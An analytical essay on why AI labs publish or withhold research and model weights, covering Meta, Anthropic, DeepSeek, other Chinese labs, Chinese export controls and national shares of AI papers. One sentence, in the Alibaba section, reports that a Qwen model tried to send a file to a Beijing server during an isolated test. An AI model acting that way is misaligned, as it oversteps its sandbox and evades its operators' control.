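Meta was the exception for two years after ChatGPT's release. In February 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) called Meta "the lone outlier" because it published its research and released Llama's weights for almost anyone to use. That July, Meta went further with a long paper on Llama 3 that gave the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of chips.

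Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a commercial reason for the policy in a July 2024 letter, writing that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving models away, and outsiders who built on Llama would improve tools that Meta used itself. On this account, Meta was open because it expected no direct revenue from models. The same economic argument implies that labs that sell access to their models have a reason to be secretive.

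The policy came apart in 2025:

- In April Meta released two Llama 4 models, which disappointed many developers, and delayed the largest. Joelle Pineau, who led the research group FAIR, announced that she was leaving.
- In June it paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence group.
- In July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and gave safety as the reason.
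- In October it cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR. The Information reported that FAIR's papers now needed an extra review.
- In November Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR in 2013, said he was leaving to start a company.

In April 2026 Meta's superintelligence group launched its first model, Muse Spark. The company did not release the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

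Revenue does not explain Meta's release decisions well. Its total revenue grew steadily both while it was releasing Llama and after it stopped, and it still earned very little from selling models. Its spending and goals did change. A company that has just spent billions to become a leading lab has more to lose by helping competitors catch up.

Meta's retreat also fits poorly with the simple formula in which a lab that is far behind loses almost nothing by publishing. Llama 4 trailed the best models, so by that formula Meta should have become more open in 2025. One possible explanation is that a lab decides based on how competitive it expects to be. Another is that Meta had learned how much its rivals gained from Llama. Chinese labs were by then releasing open models that matched or beat Meta's, so being open no longer set Meta apart.

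Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason, and it can't be dismissed, since a more capable model is more dangerous to release. But in 2024 he had argued that open models were safer because more people could inspect them, and he changed his argument in the same months that Meta changed its business plan.

Meta closed its flagship language model but kept its computer vision tools open, much as Google closed Gemini but kept its weather forecasting research open. In August 2025 Meta released the weights of DINOv3, a model that analyses images, and in November those of SAM 3, which picks out objects in pictures and video.

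### Anthropic's early restrictions

Anthropic is the clearest case against the idea that labs become more secretive as their revenue grows. It restricted publication of capabilities research when it had only just started selling a product. Its revenue then grew about 750-fold, but the policy changed little. In November 2026, Anthropic was still removing details of its methods from an outside evaluator's report.

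If anything, Anthropic has recently disclosed more as it earned more. In the autumn of 2026, when its revenue was at its highest, it disclosed figures on training compute and its loss curve and gave outside evaluators access. A lab's total disclosure can therefore rise with its revenue, but few of these disclosures would help a competitor much, so they do not show that Anthropic has become open about its methods.

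Anthropic's reason for its restrictions is less certain than their date. In March 2023, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up AI progress. Less than a year later, the reporter Albergotti wrote that it was still committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capabilities findings "for competitive purposes". The phrase is his own, not a quotation from anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic's motive may have changed, it may have had both motives from the start, or Albergotti may have paraphrased loosely.

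Its prospectus suggests that the commercial motive is now strong. According to Mowshowitz, the company mainly plans to use AI to improve AI, and it warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it cannot. That gives it a commercial reason to guard its capabilities research, so it could have started the policy for a different reason and continued it for this one.

The best defence of the economic explanation here is that labs respond to expected returns as well as current revenue. Anthropic was seeking billions of dollars from investors in the spring of 2023, and investors would not have paid for methods that anyone could read. But this defence makes the theory hard to test, because a lab's secrecy can be explained by either the revenue it has or the revenue it expects. Only a lab that expected large returns and stayed open would be evidence against the theory, and Meta was such a lab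 for at most two years.

### What a sample of four can prove

OpenAI and Anthropic both limited what they published about their methods before they had much revenue, so labs can become secretive without earning much first. DeepMind made a profit and published openly between 2020 and 2022, which shows that profit doesn't always lead to secrecy.

Four labs are too few to estimate how strongly revenue affects secrecy. If we ranked them by revenue and again by how much they withhold, the two rankings would match exactly by chance about 4% of the time, because four labs can be ordered in $4! = 24$ ways. That is just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the result would not be significant if even one pair of labs were out of order.

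Even this overstates the evidence, because the labs did not decide independently. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, researchers move between all four labs, and ChatGPT alarmed several of them at once, so their decisions in early 2023 are closer to one observation than to three. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a lab may earn more because it hides its methods.

Comparisons within a company avoid some of these problems. AlphaFold, Gemma and Meta's vision models all suggest that a lab guards what it plans to sell. But the flagship language models are both the most valuable products and the most dangerous if copied, so the motive is clear only in cases like AlphaFold 3, where a manager gave a commercial reason.

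The most useful missing number is how often labs refuse permission to publish. The number of papers a lab publishes is the number its researchers propose multiplied by the share it approves. If researchers propose 100 papers and managers approve 80%, the lab publishes 80. It would publish 40 if managers approved only 40%, or if half the researchers moved to product work and managers still approved 80% of the remaining 50 proposals. A count of published papers therefore doesn't show whether output fell because of a secrecy policy or because researchers changed jobs. DeepMind could publish its yearly approval rate without revealing what any paper was about.

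## Do Chinese labs stay open as they earn more?

Chinese labs are a more independent comparison than the four American labs, whose decisions were closely linked. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax sell access to language models much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but all five have also released the weights of strong models. If commercial returns make labs secretive, these companies should have shared less as they earned more.

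Most of the five Chinese labs have stayed open so far. Z.ai and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and multiplied their revenue while still releasing open weights. Alibaba, by far the richest of the five, kept its strongest model closed in November 2026, but it had several possible reasons. This evidence covers the release of weights more than the publication of methods.

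### DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1

DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer finances, has published a great deal about its methods. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 gave details that OpenAI and Google had stopped disclosing in 2023. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million hours of Nvidia chip time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

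In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a report on how it had taught the model to do this. The researchers gave V3 problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the training strengthened the better ones. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

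where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that problem and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. An easy problem that the model always gets right teaches it nothing, because every answer scores zero.

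A version trained only this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition without being given any worked solutions written by people. Competitors could adopt the method immediately, but DeepSeek did not release the training data or the full training code. The AI platform Hugging Face soon started a public project, Open-R1, to rebuild the missing parts.

*Nature* published DeepSeek's revised paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025, after eight outside experts had reviewed it. Few developers have submitted a leading language model to this kind of review. DeepSeek added safety tests and more detail about the data, and said the reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of the cost of training V3. It also told the reviewers that it had not deliberately copied the reasoning of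 OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train V3 might have contained some of those models' output.

R1 made DeepSeek famous within days, as ChatGPT had done for OpenAI. OpenAI didn't disclose how it built its next flagship model, but DeepSeek went on to publish more detail about R1, and in December 2025 it released the weights of a new model, V3.2, with another technical report. A sudden improvement in a lab's commercial prospects therefore doesn't always lead to secrecy.

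DeepSeek, however, had less reason than OpenAI to care about sales. In March 2025 it calculated that it would have earned $562,027 in one day if it had charged every user R1's full price, against $87,072 for renting the chips. It added that its real revenue was much lower, because its website and app were free and it charged less for V3. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the US ban on advanced chips, not money.

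### What the five labs disclose

The other four labs also published technical reports in 2025, which generally cover a model's design, size and main stages of training. That is far more than OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4. None of the labs released the training data for the models in this table.

| Lab | Method | Training data | Weights | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Detailed reports on V3 and R1; *Nature* paper | Amount and general make-up | V3, R1 and V3.2 released | At most $562,027 a day in February 2025, by its own calculation |
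| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Report on Qwen3; a blog post for Qwen4-Max | 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 | Most models released; several of the largest closed | Cloud division took 39.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Reports on k1.5 and K2 | 15.5 trillion tokens for K2 | K2 and K3.1 Pro released; k1.5 closed | Still privately owned at the start of 2026 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | Report on GLM-4.5 | About 23 trillion tokens for GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.5 released | 954 million yuan ($142 million) in the first half of 2026 |
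| MiniMax | Reports on MiniMax-01 and M1 | Types of data | MiniMax-01, M1 and M2 released | $117 million in the first half of 2026 |

Weights and research need separate treatment because a lab can release one without the other. Moonshot published its k1.5 report in January 2025, on the same day R1 came out. The report described a similar way of training a model to reason, but Moonshot did not release the weights. Meta did the opposite with Llama 4, releasing weights but no report. A count of open-weight models would include Llama 4 but not k1.5, although competitors learned more from k1.5.

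### Revenue after the stock listings

Z.ai's revenue for the first half of 2026 was nearly five times that of a year earlier, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. Z.ai used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers, but it now charges mainly for use of models on its servers through an API. 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*, reports that API sales rose from 15.2% of revenue to 86.5% in a year, while sales of installed models fell by more than half. Customers who can download a model may see less reason to pay for installation, though Z.ai was also steering its business towards API sales.

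Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) puts Z.ai's annualised API revenue at $1.6 billion in August, up from $1 billion in early July. That implies sales of about $133 million in August, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year. Investors expected much higher sales, and the shares closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August, up from an issue price of HK$116.20 in January.

MiniMax listed in the same month as Z.ai. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded the $79 million it made in all of 2025. Its annualised revenue reached $800 million in August, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026).

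These figures cast serious doubt on a simple link between revenue and secrecy. OpenAI earned $28 million in the year before it withheld GPT-4's method. Z.ai earned nearly five times as much in August 2026 alone. Yet in July, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a leading example when discussing the risks of open-weight models. According to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), MiniMax announced in August that it would release the weights of a new model.

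Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax makes a profit, so a weaker version of the theory is still possible. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the half-year, 2.2 times its revenue, and had a gross margin of 24.6% on API sales. MiniMax's research spending was about two and a half times its revenue. Being a month ahead of a competitor may still earn these companies little, in which case they lose little by helping that competitor.

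But this defence conflicts with the best explanation for the American labs' early secrecy, which is that they responded to the returns they expected. Z.ai's share price shows that its investors expected high returns. If expected returns were enough to make a lab close its models, Z.ai should have closed GLM soon after listing.

### Reasons to give a model away

A lab that is behind the leaders has little to lose by releasing a model and may gain attention, outside improvements and customers. Foster calls this kind of reasoning "strategic market openness" and expects it to remain important in AI, perhaps increasingly so. By this reasoning, Chinese labs release weights because they are catching up and would probably stop once they have caught up.

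Open weights also help Chinese labs attract foreign customers. A European bank may not want to send its documents to a server in China, but it can run a Chinese model on its own machines. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its first-half revenue outside mainland China (卜, 2026, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源*). A lab that opens its models to win users will probably start charging once those users find it hard to leave.

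US export controls have limited Chinese companies' supply of advanced chips since 2022, so some labs can't serve all the customers they attract. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its API for nearly three weeks because it was short of servers. A lab in that position loses few sales when other companies run its model. If $D$ customers would buy from a lab that kept its model closed, a fraction $\lambda$ of them would go elsewhere if it opened the model, and its chips can serve $K$ customers, then opening the model costs it no customers as long as

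$$K \le (1-\lambda)D.$$

Suppose 300 customers want a lab's model and 40% of them would use another supplier if the model were open. The lab would keep the other 180. If it had chips for only 100 customers, it would sell to 100 whether the model was open or closed. If it had chips for 400, it would serve 300 customers with a closed model and 180 with an open one. The formula ignores prices, which other suppliers would probably push down. It still predicts that labs will close their models as they get more chips, even if their technical position doesn't change.

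Liang also thought, as he said in the 2024 interview, that the advantage of a closed model was temporary and that engineers took pride in seeing others follow their work, so publishing helped DeepSeek attract and keep good people. The survey of life scientists is consistent with this explanation. It predicts openness about methods more clearly than openness about weights, since researchers get credit for ideas.

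The Chinese government has encouraged openness as well. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued an "AI Plus" plan that called for stronger open-source communities and asked universities to give students and staff credit for open-source work. If labs are mainly following policy, they should stay open for as long as the policy lasts, regardless of how much they earn.

| Explanation | When the lab reaches the frontier | When the lab depends on selling access |
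|---|---|---|
| Catching up | Closes its best models | Closes if rivals can copy what it sells |
| Winning users abroad | Stays open until users are attached | Charges for use or closes |
| Too few chips | Stays open while chips are short | Closes once it can serve most of its demand |
| Attracting staff | Keeps publishing methods | Keeps publishing unless higher pay can replace it |
| State policy | Closes if officials see the model as strategic | No change |

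Two launches in the autumn of 2026 help to separate these explanations.

### Moonshot opened its flagship and Alibaba closed its own

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Willison thought no open-weight model had ever come so close to the best closed ones.

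Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day that they were out. Moonshot was the sole supplier for less than two weeks, though a lab that opened its models only to catch up would have had good reason to hold this one back. The delay let Moonshot collect the first orders before anyone else could offer the model, a purpose similar to that of DeepMind's six-month embargo on papers.

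Moonshot also gave up fewer sales by releasing the model than the word "open" suggests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, published by Moonshot AI, describes K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", meaning roughly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 3,000 gigabytes, the memory of about 38 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Anyone may download the model, but only a company with a small data centre can run it well. Other cloud suppliers could therefore take sales from Moonshot, which still charged $10 per million tokens of output.

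Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing its weights. It offered the model through its own apps and API at $4.50 per million output tokens, and Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that it promised smaller versions soon. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the decision with earlier Qwen flagships. However, Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, while releasing most of its other models. In August 2026 it made an exception and promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba therefore seems to have returned to its older policy after briefly experimenting with opening its largest model.

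Some evidence suggests that releasing open weights did not earn Alibaba enough money. Three months before the Qwen4-Max launch, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open-weight model. Alibaba's cloud customers already paid to use its models, but most users who ran the open models in their own data centres paid nothing. Withholding the weights is a simpler way to make such users pay.

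Alibaba is also the only one of the five labs with a large public cloud business, so it is probably best placed to serve everyone who wants its model. Its choice not to open Qwen4-Max fits the explanation based on scarce chips, which predicts that the lab with the most computing power has the most to lose by opening a model. Moonshot, which has no comparable cloud business, stayed open with a stronger model. Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 48.5 for Qwen4-Max, according to Alibaba's own charts.

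Safety could also have played a part. Alibaba said it had removed training data that would make Qwen4-Max better at cyberattacks and had added training to reduce the risk of it helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Weeks earlier, Cohere had reported that Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. A closed model is harder for criminals to alter but also harder for companies like Cohere to examine, so closing the next model would protect Alibaba from embarrassment as well as the public from misuse.

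Alibaba remains more open than its American rivals about model size. It did not release Qwen4-Max's weights, but it disclosed that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, a kind of figure its rivals now withhold.

Few records link price, revenue and openness at DeepSeek, whose cheap models forced other labs to cut their prices in 2025. TechNode reported in an August 2026 headline that DeepSeek planned significant price increases for its API. DeepSeek might want to reduce demand because it is short of chips, or to earn more because it needs revenue, and the planned increase doesn't show which.

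### Downloads of Chinese and American models

If Chinese labs release weights to win users, they have had some success. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, between June 2020 and August 2025. The researchers counted one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. They counted downloads only in a model's first year, because many downloads of older models come from software that fetches them automatically and never uses them.

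Chinese developers had 6.3% of these downloads over the whole period, compared with 27.5% for American developers. But for models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China had 17.1% and the United States 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen alone accounted for about 14%, so China's lead depended on two companies.

That lead is small and depends on how the researchers assign credit. More than half the recent downloads belonged to individuals with no known affiliation or to international online groups. Some of those groups compress other companies' models so that they run on ordinary computers, and the three largest of them had over 22% of recent downloads. The country ranking credits a compressed copy of Meta's Llama to the group, not to Meta. The gap between the two countries is only about 1.3 percentage points, or 6% of 22%. Crediting the original developers would therefore put the United States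 back in front if American models' share of those three groups' downloads were about six percentage points higher than Chinese models' share.

*China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a story by the state news agency Xinhua carried on Guangming Online, cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models account for 41% of downloads in the past year. The counting method may differ from the one behind the earlier 17% figure, so some or even most of the rise could come from a change in measurement.

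Downloads are also a poor guide to revenue. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Few people who download models could run the largest ones. In 2025 the mean downloaded model had about 20 billion parameters, but the median had 406 million, which is thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba can keep most of its users and much of its reputation for openness by releasing small models while selling access to the biggest.

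The same study found that the share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed training data that others could obtain fell from about 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Users of open models therefore learned less about how developers made those models during the period when Chinese labs overtook American ones in downloads. The trend spans all countries, so Chinese labs did not cause it alone, but DeepSeek and Qwen also release weights without making their training data available.

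### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could soon influence labs' openness more than revenue does. From June 2026, officials led by the Ministry of Commerce held private talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Alibaba, Z.ai and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, took part. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

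On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. Companies may not export technologies on its prohibited list and need a licence to export those on its restricted list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, and that 23 of these 40 concern AI. The proposed prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems.

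The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). AsiaOne also reported an exemption for technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said companies could continue to export most AI technology freely.

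The exemption covers what labs have already published, so foreign companies can keep using R1's training method and the weights of K3.1 Pro whatever the final list contains. The exemption may even encourage labs to publish quickly, since a method made public before the list takes effect would not be controlled.

How the rules apply to new research is less certain, because a method is not yet public when a lab first releases it. If officials treat that first release as an export, a lab will need permission to publish anything on the restricted list. The promise of simpler licensing for open-source exports suggests that officials expect some releases to need a licence. A lab waiting for a licence would in effect be under a government publication embargo.

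The draft would probably reduce the release of model weights more than the publication of papers. A lab could sell foreign customers access to a closed model without a licence, but might need one to let them install the same model, so even a lab that wants to be open would have a reason to prefer an API. Most academic AI papers contain nothing that the lists describe, so the controls should have little direct effect on China's total number of papers. The papers at risk are the detailed reports on the largest models, which are few but unusually useful to other developers.

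The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, but from the day the draft appeared, companies had to register relevant exports in advance, including those already under way. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes a consultant as saying that a control is usually not a ban. The new rule did not prevent one of the largest open releases yet: Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on an American platform about three weeks after registration began.

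Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max the day after the comment period ended. The timing may be a coincidence, and the draft rules alone can't explain Alibaba's choice, since Moonshot faced them too. But Alibaba had taken part in the talks and may have known more about what was coming. Any Chinese lab that closes a model from now on could be doing so to avoid a licence application, so these companies are a less useful test of whether revenue leads to secrecy than they were before October 2026.

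## How the US and Chinese shares of AI papers have changed

According to Stanford HAI, China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States produced 7.3%. Most of China's research output comes from universities and government institutes, and Chinese labs' model reports are a tiny part of it. American companies would have had to publish nearly seven times as many papers to close the gap between the two countries, so their secrecy can't be the main reason for it. Secrecy may explain some of the fall in the number of American papers among the 100 most cited each year.

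### Papers, citations and the 100 most cited

China passed the United States in AI papers before most of today's frontier labs existed. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) tracks national shares using OpenAlex records and fractional counting.

| Share of the world's AI papers | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
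| China | 4.9% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 27.6% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| European Union (27 countries) | 29.5% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 12.4% |

China's share caught up with the US share in about 2006. The US share fell by 12.6 percentage points between 2000 and 2010, roughly twice as much as it has fallen since 2020. Hung also used a Chow test to find the year in which each country's trend changed most sharply. The test checks whether separate trend lines before and after a given year fit the data much better than a single line. The sharpest change came in 2006 for the United States and in 2012 for China, the EU and India. The test gave only one year per country, so it doesn't rule out a smaller change around 2023.

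These shares can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with research. China's fell by more than 11 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, which may partly reflect changes in the journals and conferences that OpenAlex covers. Hung's growth rates imply that the US share rose from about 11.2% in 2024 to 12.0% in 2025, the year Google DeepMind's embargo became public and Meta cut its research group. The 2025 records are still incomplete.

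China also leads in citations, though by less. Chinese papers received 20.6% of all AI citations in 2024, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%. China took the lead in the late 2010s, again before the labs became secretive. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives about 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China, so the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

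Hung, by contrast, reports that China overtook the United States in citations per paper around 2018 or 2019, and that by 2025 the averages were about 38 for China and 15 for the United States. An average of 38 is hard to believe for papers that had been out for a year at most. Stanford HAI's figures are more plausible, although counting joint papers in full for each country probably favors the United States a little.

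Among the 100 most cited AI papers of each year, the United States still leads, but by much less than it did.

| Papers in the top 100 with an author in | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. By chance alone, a difference as large as the American one would occur in about one in a hundred comparisons, and one as large as China's in about one in four. The American fall is therefore fairly reliable, but a few papers going the other way could have erased China's gain. Smaller countries' totals vary even more. Australia had 2 of the top 100 papers in 2023 and 14 in 2024.

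### Papers with no known country

OpenAlex could not supply a country for 39.3% of the AI papers from 2024. Those papers stay in the total, so every known country's share comes out too low. If the missing papers split among countries in the same way as the rest, a country's true share is

$$s' = \frac{s}{1-u},$$

where $s$ is its published share and $u$ is the share of papers with no known country. For China in 2024 this gives 17.76 ÷ 0.6075, or about 29.2%, and for the United States about 12.0%.

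The correction matters most in comparisons between years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave the figures for 2023, when only 20.7% of papers had no known country.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No known country | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| China, as published | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| China, known countries only | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States, as published | 9.2% | 7.3% |
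| United States, known countries only | 11.6% | 12.0% |

With the missing papers removed, China's share did not change over the year and the American share rose slightly, although the published shares of both countries fell. Multiplying the corrected shares by the world totals of about 243,000 and 258,000 papers gives a rise from about 28,100 to 30,900 American papers, whereas the published shares give a fall from roughly 22,300 to 18,800. That apparent fall comes almost entirely from gaps in a database, so it is not good evidence that American labs had stopped publishing.

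The figures for the two years come from different editions of the report and may not be fully comparable. The 2026 edition reports a 3-point fall in the US share since 2023, but the two published figures differ by only 1.9 points, so Stanford HAI seems to have revised its 2023 figure.

Nobody knows whether the missing papers divide among countries in the same proportions as the rest. The missing share nearly doubled in a year while the balance among the known papers hardly changed, as one would expect if records were disappearing from all countries at similar rates. But in 2023 the missing papers were 20.7% of papers and received only 7.5% of citations. American papers receive more citations than average, so the missing papers look more like obscure work from anywhere than like American papers.

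Among papers with a known country, China's share is 17 percentage points larger than the American share. Papers whose country is unknown would close that gap only if the American share of them were about 27 points larger than China's. China therefore leads under any reasonable assumption about these papers, but the exact size of its lead depends on the assumption.

Press coverage has added to the confusion. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) attributed to the new report a Chinese share of 23.2% of AI publications and 69.7% of AI patents. Those are the previous edition's figures for 2023, and the new edition gives 17.8% and 74.2% for 2024. The sentence on publications also gave China 20.6% of citations, which does come from the new edition, so it compared papers from one year with citations from another. The old 23.2%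 is closer to the corrected 29.2% than the new 17.8% is.

### Why databases disagree about the size of the lead

Even without the papers that have no known country, estimates of China's lead over the United States range from about two to one to about three to one. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, which excludes those papers, finds that China had roughly twice as many papers as the United States in 2025. Stanford HAI's shares give a ratio of 2.4 for 2024, and Hung's give 3.0 for 2025. All three use OpenAlex.

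The estimates differ partly because they credit joint papers differently. Hung divides credit for a joint paper between the countries (fractional counting), while Poleg and Stanford HAI give each country full credit (whole counting). Suppose a database held 60 papers by Chinese authors, 10 by American authors and 20 by equal numbers of each. Whole counting would give China 80 and the United States 30, a ratio of 2.7. Fractional counting would give them 70 and 20, a ratio of 3.5.

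Sources also define an AI paper differently. Stanford HAI runs its classifier only on papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science, which leaves out work such as a social scientist's study that uses machine learning. Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, show how much a definition can change the count. They searched another database, Web of Science, for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 24,807 records. Many of these were about using AI in particular industries, so they kept only those in eight computing categories and then deleted 818 more by hand, which left 8,604, about a third of the original results.

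They used further rules to decide which other search terms to include. They accepted a term automatically if at least 70% of the papers it returned also matched their core terms, and rejected it if no more than 30% did. For each term in between, they read 25 random abstracts from the papers the core terms had missed, and kept the term if more than half were about AI. These rules are sensible, but another team could choose different ones and get a different set of papers, so no national share of "AI papers" is accurate to a percentage point.

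### China takes the lead at the main conferences

Conference papers avoid some of these problems because there is no dispute about which papers NeurIPS accepted. The best early figures come from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, which recorded the employers of 675 authors from 175 randomly chosen 2019 NeurIPS papers and did the same for 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results for both years.

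| Conference | Unit of counting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | Sampled authors | 59% | 11% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Sampled authors | 42% | 28% |
| ICML 2024 | Author entries | 4,639 | 3,106 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Author entries | 9,058 | 12,046 |
| ICLR 2026 | Institution credits | 3,785 | 5,000 |

The figures for ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2025 come from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics (*ICML 2024 Venue Overview* and *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*). They must count authors rather than papers, because NeurIPS accepted only about 5,300 papers in 2025. The United States was still ahead at ICLR in 2025, according to a count based on Scopus in jmsallan's *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*. In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) examined every paper accepted at NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and likewise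 found that China had become the largest contributor and was growing fastest.

China took the lead at the top conferences in about 2025, almost twenty years after it did so in papers as a whole. The shift continued in the later years, but it was well under way before ChatGPT came out. Between 2019 and 2022, the US share fell by 17 percentage points and the Chinese share rose by 17, and researchers submitted their papers for NeurIPS 2022 about six months before ChatGPT's release. The timing of China's lead is therefore weak evidence that the labs' secrecy caused it.

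Google's share of American author entries fell from 12.5% at ICML 2024 to 6.1% at NeurIPS 2025, assuming all its authors worked in the United States. It had 580 entries at ICML, more than any other institution, and 550 at NeurIPS, which had about twice as many papers. A lab that was holding papers back would produce this pattern, though the two conferences differ in other ways. The effect on the national totals is modest. If Google had kept its 12.5% share, the American total at NeurIPS would have been about 9,700 entries, still well below China's 12,046.

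SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five* gives China and the United States a combined 8,785 papers, but Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists only 5,343 accepted papers in total. SuanNi's count must therefore give full credit to every institution on a paper. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, an AI-written news summary, says more than half of the accepted papers came from mainland China and Hong Kong, whereas SuanNi gives Chinese institutions about 40% of the posters. Both could be right, because a paper from one Chinese and two foreign institutions counts fully towards PulseAugur's figure, but only a third of its credits go to China in SuanNi's.

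American institutions did better among the 223 papers that ICLR's organisers chose for a talk instead of a poster. They had 40.5% of the credits for these papers and Chinese institutions had 28.8%, according to BestHub's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*. About 6% of American credits were for talks, compared with about 3% of Chinese credits. Microsoft and Meta had the most talk credits among American institutions, with 15 and 14, ahead of MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Companies therefore matter much more to the American record for talks than to the American total, and Microsoft and Meta were still publishing.

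One-year changes at conferences can be as unreliable as those in the databases. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* relays Stanford's counts of papers at selected conferences on responsible AI, which covers subjects such as bias and interpretability. The US count fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. American work on the subject is unlikely to have halved in a year when the conferences grew. Secrecy is also a poor explanation, because labs mainly restrict research on capabilities. A change in how Stanford sorted the papers seems more likely, and the fact that the US count fell by exactly half is another reason to doubt the figures.

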